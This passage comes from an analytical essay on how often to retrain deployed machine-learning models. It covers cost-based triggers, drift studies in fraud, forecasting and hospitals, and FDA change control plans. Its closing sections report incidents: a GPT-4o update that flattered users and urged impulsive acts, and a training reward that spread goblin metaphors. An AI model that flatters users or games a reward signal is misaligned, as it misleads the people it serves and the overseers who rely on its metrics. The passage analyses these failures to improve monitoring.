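The budget limited the number of retrainings but didn't penalize each one, so a policy gained nothing by leaving some unused. Under gradual drift, ADWIN used only 30% of its budget. The schedule retrained seven or eight more times per run and avoided about 800 errors. It was therefore the better policy only if avoiding about 100 errors justified an extra retraining.

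Dasari also considered a public dataset of 590,000 card payments but excluded it at the screening stage, which kept only datasets on which the shift harmed the model. Of the dataset's 428 inputs, 190 had shifted by a statistically clear margin, yet the model did not consistently get worse. ADWIN used its whole budget on false alarms in 51 of 54 trial settings, because fraud was rare and the error rate fluctuated. The screening rule is sensible for comparing repairs, but it leaves out the harmless drift that a fraud team may often see.

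### Small updates after every case

In other runs, the model also made a small correction after every case, and the choice of retraining policy then hardly mattered. On the artificial data, accuracy after the change was 77.4% with no retraining and 77.1% to 77.2% with the three policies. None of the 54 comparisons between policies met the standard Dasari had set in advance for a practically important difference.

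This agrees with Box and Jenkins's "chemical" case, where adjustment is almost free. The small corrections also keep one unusual case from changing the model much.

A fraud team could not easily copy this. The classifier received each correct label immediately, but fraud labels can arrive weeks late. Its updates also went live without tests or approval. If each update needed a canary deployment, it would have a fixed cost, and the team would again have to decide when to update. Dasari adds that the result may not hold for deep networks.

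On the loan data, scheduled retraining did slightly worse than no retraining (70.2% against 71.5%). Each full retraining used a small sample of recent loans and lost some of what the continually updated model had learned.

### Slow releases

With frozen models, raising the delay from 11 to 520 cases lowered the schedule's accuracy by less than one point under abrupt and gradual drift, but by 4.9 points under recurring drift, where each state lasted only 1,000 cases. In the dead-band model, too, delay adds little loss unless the world changes again before the repair arrives.

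Long delays can also cause scheduled retrainings to be skipped. Dasari allowed only one retraining at a time. With a budget of 20, the schedule called for one every 500 cases, so a delay of 520 cases blocked every second retraining and left about ten. A team can avoid this by making sure its release process is shorter than its retraining interval.

The same delay raised the error threshold's accuracy after an abrupt change from 49.3% to 71.7%, slightly above the schedule's average of 70.3%. Because of the wait between retrainings, the threshold triggered only 3.7 of them before the change, which left enough for 4.2 afterwards. A minimum interval between retrainings should give the same protection without a slow release.

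### When every action has a price

Sadeghian and colleagues penalized each action instead of capping the number of actions. A policy's score was its number of correct predictions minus the penalties for its actions. They expressed the penalty for a retraining as a number of wrong predictions, and set the penalty for an alert at 5% of that and for a rollback at 20%. They used eight public data streams and five more that they made by adding drift or data faults to public ones. The labels arrived 800 cases late.

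They compared their three-response policy with six others, including retraining every 2,700 cases, retraining at every ADWIN alarm, and never retraining.

When each retraining counted as one wrong prediction, the schedule scored higher than ADWIN on seven streams and lower on six. One of the two had the top score on every stream, although on a control stream without drift, ADWIN tied with never retraining. Policies that retrain often can be expected to do well when the penalty for retraining is so small.

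At a retraining cost of 200, the schedule fell from the best average rank to fifth among the six policies that ignore this cost when making decisions. But it still retrained every 2,700 cases, whereas the square-root rule for calendar schedules says the interval should be 14 times longer after a 200-fold rise in cost. The drop in rank therefore shows the effect of keeping an interval that no longer suits the retraining cost, which a well-run team would have changed.

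The three-response policy was not the overall winner at any price. On four streams, there was a range of prices within which it beat the schedule, ADWIN and never retraining all at once:

| Stream | Cost of one retraining, in wrong predictions |
|---|---|
| Electricity prices, with a data fault and then abrupt drift | 41 to 1,013 |
| Forest cover | 146 to 1,706 |
| Forest cover, with added gradual drift | 162 to 1,984 |
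| Electricity prices, with added abrupt drift | 237 to 961 |

These four streams come from only two original datasets. Four other streams had no such range. On the remaining five, whether there was such a range depended on which cases the canary test happened to send to the new model.

The ranges have two ends because the three-response policy makes the same decisions whatever retraining costs. At costs below the range, a policy that retrains more often gains enough accuracy to justify the extra retraining. At costs above it, even the three-response policy's few retrainings cost more than they save. A dead band avoids this problem by widening as retraining gets more expensive.

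A team can't look up its own price directly in the table. If a fraud model's mistakes cost $20 each, a $40,000 retraining costs as much as 2,000 mistakes, which is just above all four ranges. But the whole forest-cover stream has 581,012 cases, which a model making 50,000 decisions a week would handle in less than 12 weeks. Retraining prevents more errors when the model makes more decisions or stays in use longer, so it can be worth a higher price.

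### A policy that takes the price into account

One of the six alternatives did take the cost of retraining into account. After an ADWIN alarm, it multiplied the model's drop in accuracy by the number of cases a repair was expected to benefit, and retrained only if the result at least equaled that cost. At costs of 1 and 10, it beat the three-response policy on ten of the 13 streams. At a cost of 1,000, it did clearly better than that policy on seven streams and clearly worse on five.

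On the forest-cover stream, at the highest retraining cost, the trigger almost stopped retraining and accuracy fell to 42.5%. It probably underestimated how long the benefit of retraining would last. It set this horizon to the average gap between past ADWIN alarms or 2,700 cases, whichever was longer, but after a lasting change, retraining keeps preventing errors well beyond the next alarm. With a horizon of 2,700 cases and a cost equal to 1,000 errors, accuracy has to fall by 37 points before the trigger retrains.

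The right horizon depends on the kind of drift. For a random walk, it is one-sixth of the average time between adjustments, and after a sudden shift, it is how much longer the new conditions will last. The time between alarms doesn't measure either of these, and false alarms shorten that gap.

### What the test release cost

Sadeghian and colleagues scored their policy by counting each retraining as equal to one wrong prediction. Removing the canary raised the score on 11 of 13 streams and lowered it on one. It also eliminated rollbacks, which could happen only during a canary. The two stages added about 3,700 cases to each release, and the canary rejected many models that would have been improvements. Adding a canary to plain ADWIN retraining caused about 57 rollbacks per run on the forest-cover stream.

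This is a reason to count the delay and the rejected models as drawbacks of a careful release, but only a weak reason to stop testing, because the score treats every wrong prediction alike. Many teams run a canary to avoid rare, severe failures, such as a release that blocks every customer's card, and an average over ordinary errors gives these failures little weight.

The full cycle of waiting for labels, retraining and testing took about 6,400 cases. On three streams the changes were far enough apart for a cycle to finish between them, and at a price of one the three-response policy beat ADWIN on two of the three. On four streams the changes were too close together, and the policy lost to ADWIN on three and roughly tied on the fourth. These results fit the theory, but one of the two wins became a loss with a second type of classifier.

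The policy was much better than ADWIN at avoiding needless retrainings. On the five streams where the researchers knew when the added change began, it retrained before that point between an eighth and a third as often. It still scored lower than ADWIN on four of the five when the penalty for each retraining was set to one. When the penalty is low, missing a change does much more harm than a false alarm.

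Removing the 800-case label delay improved the score on one group of streams but lowered it by about 21,000 on another. This is harder to reconcile with the theory, because getting labels sooner can't hurt a well-chosen policy, which could always wait before using them. The policy's other settings probably didn't suit the faster labels. Of 21 such setting changes, ten helped one group of streams and hurt the other, so a team should test a trigger's settings on its own data before trusting them.

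### A trigger with 25 audits per window

*Confidence Is Not a Promise* compares a retraining trigger that had very few labels with a schedule that retrains every 3,000 requests. A model sorts requests into five intents, handles those it classifies with high confidence, and passes the rest to people. The guarantee is that at least 95% of the model's own decisions will be correct, and people audit 5% of those decisions. The trigger retrains the model when the audits imply at least a 99% probability that its accuracy on the requests it handles is below 95%.

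Each stream had 9,000 requests, with a change somewhere between the 3,000th and the 5,000th. A wrong decision by the model cost 10 units, each review by a person cost one, and retraining was free. The average cost per request was:

| What changed | Trigger | Schedule |
|---|---|---|
| New topics appeared | 0.764 | 0.720 |
| Some intents swapped labels | 0.825 | 0.806 |
| The language changed, with almost no effect on accuracy | 0.402 | 0.466 |
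| Nothing | 0.433 | 0.482 |

The schedule cost less than the trigger when the change did harm. When the change was harmless, the trigger cost less and seldom retrained, while the schedule always retrained three times.

The trigger's first retraining came a median of 1,924 requests late under one harmful change and 2,792 under the other. The trigger had about 25 audits for every 500 requests. At 95% accuracy, a sample of 25 has a standard error of 4.4 points, and the new topics lowered the accuracy of an unrepaired model's own decisions by only 6 points, so several windows had to pass before the evidence could reach 99%.

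The trigger also gave too much weight to old audits, which lost only 5% of their weight with each new window. That rate can suit slow drift but be much too slow for a sudden shift. If the change came at the 4,000th request, the audits from before it still outweighed the later ones 2,000 requests afterwards. When the researchers used counts from each window instead, the cost under new topics fell by 0.048, slightly more than the schedule's lead.

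A more conservative statistical bound, which requires stronger evidence before retraining, led to fewer retrainings and raised the cost under both harmful changes. This supports the argument against strict limits on false alarms when a false alarm leads only to an extra retraining.

The comparison also depended on the cost of retraining. When each retraining cost as much as 50 reviews, the schedule's advantage under the harmful changes (new topics and swapped labels) was no longer statistically detectable, and the trigger's advantage in the other two cases grew. Based on average costs, the trigger would become cheaper than the schedule when a retraining cost as much as about 190 reviews for new topics, or about 100 for swapped labels.

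Under both harmful changes, a policy that never retrained did better than either the trigger or the schedule. It reset the model's confidence cut-off in every window, so the model passed more requests to people when its accuracy fell. Its cost was 0.668 per request under new topics and 0.773 under swapped labels. But it needed 302 and 572 labels per 1,000 requests, compared with 110 and 133 for the trigger. With new topics, the model still failed to meet its guarantee in 37% of the windows after the change. Resetting the cut-off limited the harm quickly and at low cost, but someone still had to decide what to do about the model.

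### Retraining less often in forecasting

Zanotti (2025), in *On the retraining frequency of global forecasting models*, examines whether retailers need to retrain their sales forecasting models whenever new figures arrive, as they commonly do. The study tests ten kinds of model, each trained on thousands of products at once, on about 28,000 daily sales series from Walmart and 15,000 weekly series from online sellers. The retraining intervals range from one week to a year.

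For most of the models, retraining less often hardly changed the accuracy of the central forecast. Even with no retraining for a year, all but one kind of model lost less than 5% in accuracy. Forecasts of the range of likely sales suffered more, by up to 5% or 6% on the Walmart data. Retraining monthly instead of weekly often cut computing time by about 75%. For a retailer the size of Walmart, Zanotti estimates an average computing cost of about $750,000 with weekly retraining on daily data, and close to $250,000 with no retraining.

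The dead-band model gives long intervals when drift is slow, and Zanotti attributes the result to stable demand. Many of the models also take recent sales as inputs, so their forecasts can follow a change in demand without retraining. *Analyzing the retraining frequency of global forecasting models* (2025) finds that such models' forecasts often stay accurate and stable over a wide range of retraining periods.

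On the weekly data, however, retraining moderately less often made the forecasts significantly more accurate. The dead-band model does not predict this for a schedule, because if each new model starts with the same expected error, replacing the old one sooner should help or make no difference. Stable demand explains why waiting did no harm, but not why it improved accuracy.

Zanotti suggests updating models only when their errors pass a threshold, but does not test this rule. It would have helped little on this data, because leaving a model alone did little harm.

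### Hospital models

Hospitals offer a clearer case of harmful drift. Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model*, simulated five years of predictions at Perth Children's Hospital. The model estimates each patient's chance of admission, and the sum of those chances gives the number of beds needed that day. The researchers compared nine schedules and a model that was never retrained:

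| Retraining interval | Average daily error (beds) |
|---|---|
| 1 week | 2.57 |
| 2 weeks | 2.61 |
| 1 month | 2.73 |
| 2 months | 2.88 |
| 3 months | 3.69 |
| 6 months | 3.53 |
| 1 year | 4.08 |
| 2 years | 3.94 |
| 3 years | 5.86 |
| Never | 7.69 |

The errors for weekly, fortnightly and monthly retraining were not significantly different, and Williams and colleagues recommend retraining at least monthly. Whether that advice is right depends on the burden of each retraining. Taken at face value, the average errors make monthly retraining the best of the ten schedules if that burden equals three to nine beds of daily error. Above about 29 beds, retraining every six months would be better than every month. The computing takes only five minutes, so the burden depends mostly on how much checking and approval the hospital requires.

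Retraining less often did not always increase the error. Retraining every six months did better than every three, and every two years did better than every year. All the schedules were tested on the same history, in which the data changed markedly in early 2022, during Western Australia's first large wave of COVID-19. A schedule that happened to retrain at a good moment would look better than it would on average.

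The choice of metric mattered more than the exact interval. Between 2019 and 2024, the unretrained model's ROC-AUC fell from 0.85 to 0.80, and its bed error rose from 2.7 to 10.6. A team watching only ROC-AUC would have seen a modest decline while the model was missing more than ten admissions a day. Bed error is the same kind of error as the deviation in the running example.

At a second hospital, bed error did not differ significantly between quarterly and half-yearly retraining. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* (Williams, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) reports an average bed error over six years of 7.4 with no retraining, 4.5 with quarterly retraining and 4.0 with half-yearly retraining. (The paper's abstract swaps the last two figures.) Bed error rose over the six years even with retraining, perhaps because each new model learned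 from all the past data, in which recent changes were a small part. In the dead-band model this is partial repair, and retraining more often is an inefficient way to make up for it.

The second hospital's data also show the weakness of fixed PSI cut-offs. The index for patients' presenting complaints was above the rebuilding level of 0.25 in all but one quarter, yet in 2018 the original model did about as well as the retrained ones.

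### Triggers in medicine

Some clinical studies favour triggers. In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, a hospital model performed better when updated after a detected shift than when updated at fixed intervals. This conflicts with Dasari's result, but the shift test worked best with a strict significance level of 0.01 and 1,000 patient encounters, five times as many cases as Dasari's error window. Both choices reduce false alarms, which used up Dasari's budget.

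*Comparison of Methods for Incorporating Related Data When Developing Clinical Prediction Models* describes a study by Davis and colleagues that used a trigger to determine both when to update a model and how extensively. The study compared three versions of a model predicting kidney injury after a heart procedure: the original, one retrained every year, and one updated only when monitoring indicated a need. Over six years, the monitored model needed one full retraining and two recalibrations, and its predictions were the best calibrated of the three.

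A smaller update can also be more accurate than a larger one. Ma, Jia and Zhang, in *Temporal maintenance of an adolescent suicide attempt screening score in national surveys*, found that shifting every prediction by a constant was more reliable than refitting the whole score when the error was mostly the same across all risk levels and recent outcomes were few. They also found that routine updating could add variability, as it can in the dead-band model with imperfect retraining.

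Monitoring can also let a team avoid retraining. *Machine learning and clinician predictions of antibiotic resistance in Enterobacterales bloodstream infections* covers a period when resistance rates were fairly stable. On patients from 2023, the original model, a fully retrained one and an incrementally updated one performed about equally well. Training took around a minute, so keeping the original model would have saved the hospital almost no computing, but it would have saved the work of validating and approving a replacement that was no better.

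## Where balancing costs sets the wrong threshold

The dead-band rule finds the threshold that minimizes costs for whoever supplies the cost figures. That threshold can be wrong if some harm is too severe to weigh against the cost of a release, or if most of the harm falls on people other than the developer. The rule can also fail if every release redefines the target, or if nobody measures what has changed.

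### A limit that must not be crossed

If cost grows with the square of the deviation, a five-point deviation costs the fraud team $25,000 a week, less than one retraining. But suppose that at five points the company would break its contract with a card network and could lose the right to process payments. Five points is then a hard limit, and the team must keep the probability of reaching it below a small stated level, whatever a release costs.

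The team has to act well before five points, for two reasons. It knows the deviation only from its filtered estimate, which has a standard error of 0.94 points. A release also takes time, say four weeks, and in four weeks the deviation typically moves by 0.5 × √4, or one point. The two errors are independent, so together they have a standard deviation of

√(0.94² + 1²) = 1.37 points.

If the team accepts a 1% chance that the old model will be over the limit when its replacement arrives, it needs a margin of 2.33 standard deviations, or 3.2 points. It should therefore start retraining at 1.8 points instead of 2.8. In general, the highest safe trigger is

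L − z√(r² + σ²D),

where L is the limit, r the standard error of the estimate, D the delay in weeks, and z the number of standard deviations that matches the allowed probability. The team should use this trigger or the economic one, whichever is lower.

Noise in the audits left the economic trigger unchanged, but it does change this one. A noisier estimate makes it more likely that the model is already near the limit, and the team can compensate only by acting sooner. These results come from the model:

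| Payments audited per week | Weeks to release | Allowed chance of a breach | Highest safe trigger (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0 | 1% | 2.8 |
| 1,600 | 4 | 1% | 2.3 |
| 400 | 4 | 1% | 1.8 |
| 100 | 4 | 1% | 1.1 |
| 400 | 8 | 1% | 1.1 |
| 400 | 4 | 0.1% | 0.8 |

With an allowance of 0.1%, the estimate would reach the trigger about every two weeks, so the next retraining would be due before the last retrained model was released. If a release took 12 weeks, even a model that seemed to be exactly on target would have a 1.1% chance of ending up past the limit, so no trigger would be low enough.

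A team in that position needs a faster response than retraining, such as sending every doubtful payment to an analyst until the new model is ready. Because the relevant delay is the time until the harm stops, a fallback that works at once would let the fraud team wait until 2.8 points, which happens to be the economic trigger.

The 1.8-point trigger also gives less protection than it seems to. If the team checks weekly, the estimate will be 0.29 points past the trigger on average when the team acts, so the trigger should be about 1.5. The 1% is only the chance of being over the limit on the day the new model arrives, and the chance of crossing it at some time during the four weeks is almost 2%.

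A 1% chance of a late release per retraining is also more than 1% per year if the team retrains more than once a year. With a 2.8-point trigger, 5.4% of new models would arrive late, after the old model had gone over the limit, which is one late release in 11 years. Lowering the trigger to 1.8 points cuts the share to 1%, but the team then retrains every 13 weeks instead of every 31, so it would still have a late release every 25 years.

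An economist might reply that no limit is absolute. The narrower band costs an extra $53,000 a year and prevents about one late release every 19 years, so it is better than the 2.8-point band only if a late release does more than about $1 million of damage. Losing the right to process payments could easily cost that much. A team that included the cost of a breach in its calculation would then also choose a narrower band, without treating the limit as absolute.

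That reply is convincing when the loss is the company's own and has a price. It is much weaker when nobody can give a credible figure for the harm, as with a model that might help someone make a biological weapon. The probability may be just as doubtful, because the 1% estimate is based on drift happening in many small steps. A broken data feed could move the fraud model six points overnight, with no warning from any trigger. The team would handle that kind of failure better by limiting the consequences directly, for example by capping how many payments the model may block in an hour.

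### Harm that falls on other people

The running example's $1,000 per squared point covers the harm to everyone. Much of it would fall on customers whose payments the model refuses and on merchants who lose the sale. Suppose the developer pays for only one-sixteenth of the harm and ignores the rest. The trigger varies inversely with the fourth root of the harm counted, so the developer's band is twice as wide as it should be, at 5.6 points. The average interval between retrainings grows from 31 weeks to 124.

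The total cost to everyone more than doubles, from $2,580 a week to about $5,490. The wider band saves the developer roughly $730 a week but costs other people $3,630, about five times as much.

Liability law can make the developer bear some of this cost. If the developer had to compensate everyone in full, the trigger that minimized its own costs would also be the right one for society. But a cardholder whose payment fails rarely knows that a stale model was responsible, and few people would sue over one refused purchase.

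The correction doesn't have to be complete. If the developer bears half of the harm, the total cost is only 6% above the minimum, the same excess that a twofold error in the cost of a release produces. If the developer bears a quarter, the excess is 25%. Raising the developer's share from a sixteenth to a quarter would therefore remove more than three-quarters of the excess.

A negligence rule could work even if most victims never sued over ordinary drift. Under it, the developer pays only if it failed to take reasonable care, which a court could define as acting at the trigger that minimizes the total cost to everyone. A developer that acted at 2.8 points would owe nothing. If a developer waited until 5.6 points and had to pay for all the harm, its costs would be four times as high as if it had complied. But the court would need records of the estimated deviation, which only the developer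 has.

Developers can also ignore costs that their releases impose on others. Suppose 60 banks use the fraud model and each spends $10,000 testing a new version. A release then costs $640,000 in total, not just the developer's own $40,000. For the same total harm from drift, the right trigger is twice as high, so a developer that ignored its customers' testing would retrain too often.

Regulators face a similar problem, because a rule that makes each change safer may also make it more expensive. In the United States, the maker of a medical device generally needs new authorization from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. If this requirement made a release 16 times more expensive, the maker would tolerate twice as much drift, just as it would if it counted only one-sixteenth of the harm.

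The FDA addresses this with the predetermined change control plan, which its *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) explains for devices that use AI. In the plan, the maker describes the changes it intends to make, how it will develop and test them, and their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorizes the plan along with the device, the maker can make those changes without a new application. The current edition is from August 2025, and a summary by the law firm Knobbe Martens lists the same three components.

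According to the FDA, deviating from a plan would generally make the device "adulterated and misbranded", and the agency can respond with a seizure or an injunction. But a maker that decides not to carry out a planned change has not deviated, so the plan makes retraining cheaper without requiring it. The plan also doesn't change the harm from a stale model. The FDA does expect makers to keep monitoring safety and performance as they make changes.

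Few makers have used the option. Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans*, identified 794 AI-enabled devices that the FDA authorized from 2023 to 2025, of which 43 (5.4%) had a plan. Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, reports that they concluded makers still face unidentified barriers. One possible reason is that a plan has its own fixed cost, so a maker that expects to retrain once in a device's lifetime would gain little from one.

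### Small changes that add up

The fraud model's average predicted risk can be checked against the observed fraud rate, so an error carried over from an earlier version would still show up. Many other properties have no such outside target, and teams often judge them by comparing each version with the one before. Suppose the fraud model wrongly blocks 1% of honest payments, and a new version passes if it adds no more than 0.2 percentage points. Ten releases could each pass and together raise the figure to 3%.

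Small changes probably wouldn't add up to a large one if they were random. Ten independent changes, each typically 0.2 points in either direction, would typically add up to about 0.6 points. Larger totals need a cause that pushes in the same direction each time. Retraining from scratch may even erase earlier changes, as it does for properties that training sets at random.

OpenAI found such a push in its own models, which had started to mention goblins. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces these mentions across several releases. After GPT-5.1 came out, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%, which did not look especially alarming at the time. Staff and users noticed an even bigger rise with GPT-5.4.

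An optional "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. While training that personality, OpenAI had unknowingly given high rewards to metaphors with creatures. The habit then spread to responses without the personality, and some of the models' own responses went into later training data, where they could reinforce it. OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, but GPT-5.5, which had begun training before anyone found the cause, mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did.

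A rise of 175% multiplies the rate by 2.75. If a developer tolerated a rise of that size at every release, measured from the previous version, the rate would be about 21 times the original after three releases. A few mentions of goblins do no harm, but the same arithmetic would apply to a dangerous habit.

A fixed reference point prevents this. If every version of the fraud model had to stay within 0.2 points of the original, the total loss over all ten releases could not exceed 0.2 points. A fixed reference also helps when tests are imprecise. Suppose a test can detect only a loss of more than one point, and each release loses half a point. Comparing each release with the previous one would never detect the loss, but comparing it with the original would detect it at the third release, when the total reaches 1.5 points.

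The FDA recommends that makers test each modified device against both the original and the last modified version, discuss how one change affects another, and describe the cumulative effect of all the changes. In one FDA example, the maker of software that warns of sudden deterioration in intensive-care patients wants to retrain it to reduce false alarms. The maker may do so if the software's sensitivity stays within a set margin of the original device's, so the total loss of sensitivity cannot exceed that margin, however many times the maker retrains.

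US law applies the same idea to later products. A maker can often get a device cleared by showing that it is substantially equivalent to an earlier device, called the predicate. If the predicate has a change control plan, the comparison must use the version that existed before any changes under the plan. The modified version can become a predicate only after the FDA has cleared it in a later submission, so the baseline can't move without a review. In that review, the FDA looks at how the device performs now, and says it doesn't intend to re-examine whether each change made under the plan was adequate.

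A fixed reference also has weaknesses. If the team runs the original fraud model on today's payments, the standard gets easier to meet every year because that model is decaying. Once the original is four points off target, a replacement that is 3.9 points off would count as an improvement. Using the original's recorded performance avoids this, but may set a standard that no model can meet if fraud has become harder to predict. The FDA wants makers to state that they won't release a change if it fails its tests and they can't resolve the failure. This could leave a maker with an old model that is worse than the one it rejected.

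Reusing the same test data also causes a problem, because developers gradually learn what passes. The FDA asks makers who plan to reuse test data how they will prevent this.

The previous version is still the better comparison for finding a fault in the latest release, because fewer things have changed. A team can use it for this and keep a separate, fixed limit on the total change since the last full review. Anthropic's rule for publishing risk analyses between its scheduled reports has a similar effect, because the comparison is with the last analysis rather than the last release.

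Someone still has to decide who may move the baseline. In August 2026, the International Medical Device Regulators Forum finalized its own principles for these plans. Al-Faruque (2026), in *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs*, reports that changes under a plan must stay within the software's original intended use, and that revising the plan itself will usually require a new authorization. The fraud team could likewise let engineers release models within the limit and make someone else responsible for changing it.

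### What the metrics miss

A fixed baseline would have caught the mentions of goblins only if someone had been counting them. OpenAI started counting because a safety researcher had come across a few and asked colleagues to include the word in a check. Two earlier incidents, one at OpenAI and one at Anthropic, show what can happen when the metrics don't cover a more serious change.

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

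OpenAI says in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that its standard evaluations generally looked good and that the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but none of the tests before release tracked sycophancy. OpenAI relied on the metrics over the testers' impressions and released the update.

Part of the cause was a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, which supports the FDA's advice to consider how changes interact.

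After watching early use and user feedback for two days, OpenAI could see by Sunday that the model was misbehaving. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation, to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday it began fully restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. A hard limit needs this kind of fallback, with a quick partial repair followed by a slower complete one.

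OpenAI then began adding tests for sycophancy to its release process. It committed to blocking a launch over problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality, even if the evidence was qualitative and the metrics looked good. It also promised to give more weight to testers' judgment and, in some cases, to let volunteers try a model before release.

Anthropic's problems in August and September 2025 came from three overlapping bugs in the systems that run its models, which the company describes in *A postmortem of three recent issues*. The first bug began on 5 August and sent 0.8% of requests for the Claude Sonnet 4 model to servers set up for much longer inputs. A routine change on 29 August made this far more common, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. About 30% of people using Claude Code, the company's coding tool, had at least one message go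 to the wrong kind of server.

The other two bugs appeared on 25 and 26 August. One occasionally inserted Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. The other involved a compiler fault that sometimes made the system skip the most probable next word.

Users began reporting worse answers in early August, but Anthropic struggled to distinguish these reports from normal variation in feedback. It began investigating only in late August, when complaints had become more frequent and persistent. Its evaluations "simply didn't capture the degradation users were reporting", partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. Privacy controls also limited which conversations engineers could read. Anthropic's incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), records on 12 September, more than five weeks after the first bug appeared, that the company had found the causes and put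 mitigations in place.

An average can hide a fault like the first one. Suppose a model normally fails 20% of tasks, and a request sent to the wrong server is 10 percentage points more likely to fail. If 0.8% of requests are misrouted, the overall failure rate rises by 0.08 points, and a team would need to grade about a million tasks before the rise reached two standard errors. If 16% are misrouted, the team would need only 2,500. Some users would fare much worse than the average suggests. In Anthropic's case, once a request had gone to the wrong server, follow-up messages were likely to go there too.

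Anthropic responded by developing more sensitive evaluations and committing to run them continuously on its production systems. It also planned better tools for investigating complaints without compromising privacy.

The following spring, users were still noticing problems before the metrics showed them. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* covers three changes from March and April 2026. The first lowered the default amount of reasoning to make Claude Code respond faster. The second contained a bug that made the model keep discarding its earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for an hour. The third was an instruction to write shorter answers.

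At first, neither Anthropic's evaluations nor its employees' own use of the tool reproduced the reported problems. The instruction to be brief had passed several weeks of internal testing, but when Anthropic later ran a broader set of evaluations, one showed a 3% drop in performance. Anthropic reversed or fixed all three changes by 20 April. It now plans to run a broad set of evaluations on every change to Claude Code's system prompt. Changes that might make the model less capable will also get a waiting period and a gradual release.

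These faults were in the product built around the model, so better tests of the servers would not have caught them. Anthropic could quickly confirm that the underlying service was unaffected. The lower reasoning setting differed from the other two faults because Anthropic's tests had shown its effect, which was slightly lower intelligence in return for much shorter waits. Under the dead-band rule, the company had measured the deviation but misjudged how much it mattered to users compared with the shorter waits.

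A narrower dead band would not have helped with the GPT-4o update. The ratings improved while the model's behavior got worse, so a trigger based on them would have been less likely to go off. Defenders of the rule can fairly answer that any policy that relies on metrics has this problem, including releasing on a schedule once the tests look good. Catching this kind of failure depends on how the team looks for harms it has not thought to measure.

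A team can filter user complaints over time just as it filters its audits. But complaints cover only harm that users notice and dislike, so they can miss flattery, which many people enjoy. Teams also need people to examine a random sample of the model's work on a regular schedule, without a fixed list of things to check.

All the faults in these accounts came from the developers' own changes rather than from outside drift, which suggests counting the risk of an unnoticed fault as part of the cost of a release. If each new fraud model had a 5% chance of a hidden fault that did $400,000 of damage, the expected cost of a retraining would rise by $20,000 and the best trigger would rise from 2.8 points to 3.1. Unseen harm from releases justifies a wider band because retraining less often gives the team fewer chances to introduce a fault, but a wider band also gives unseen harm from outside drift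 longer to grow.
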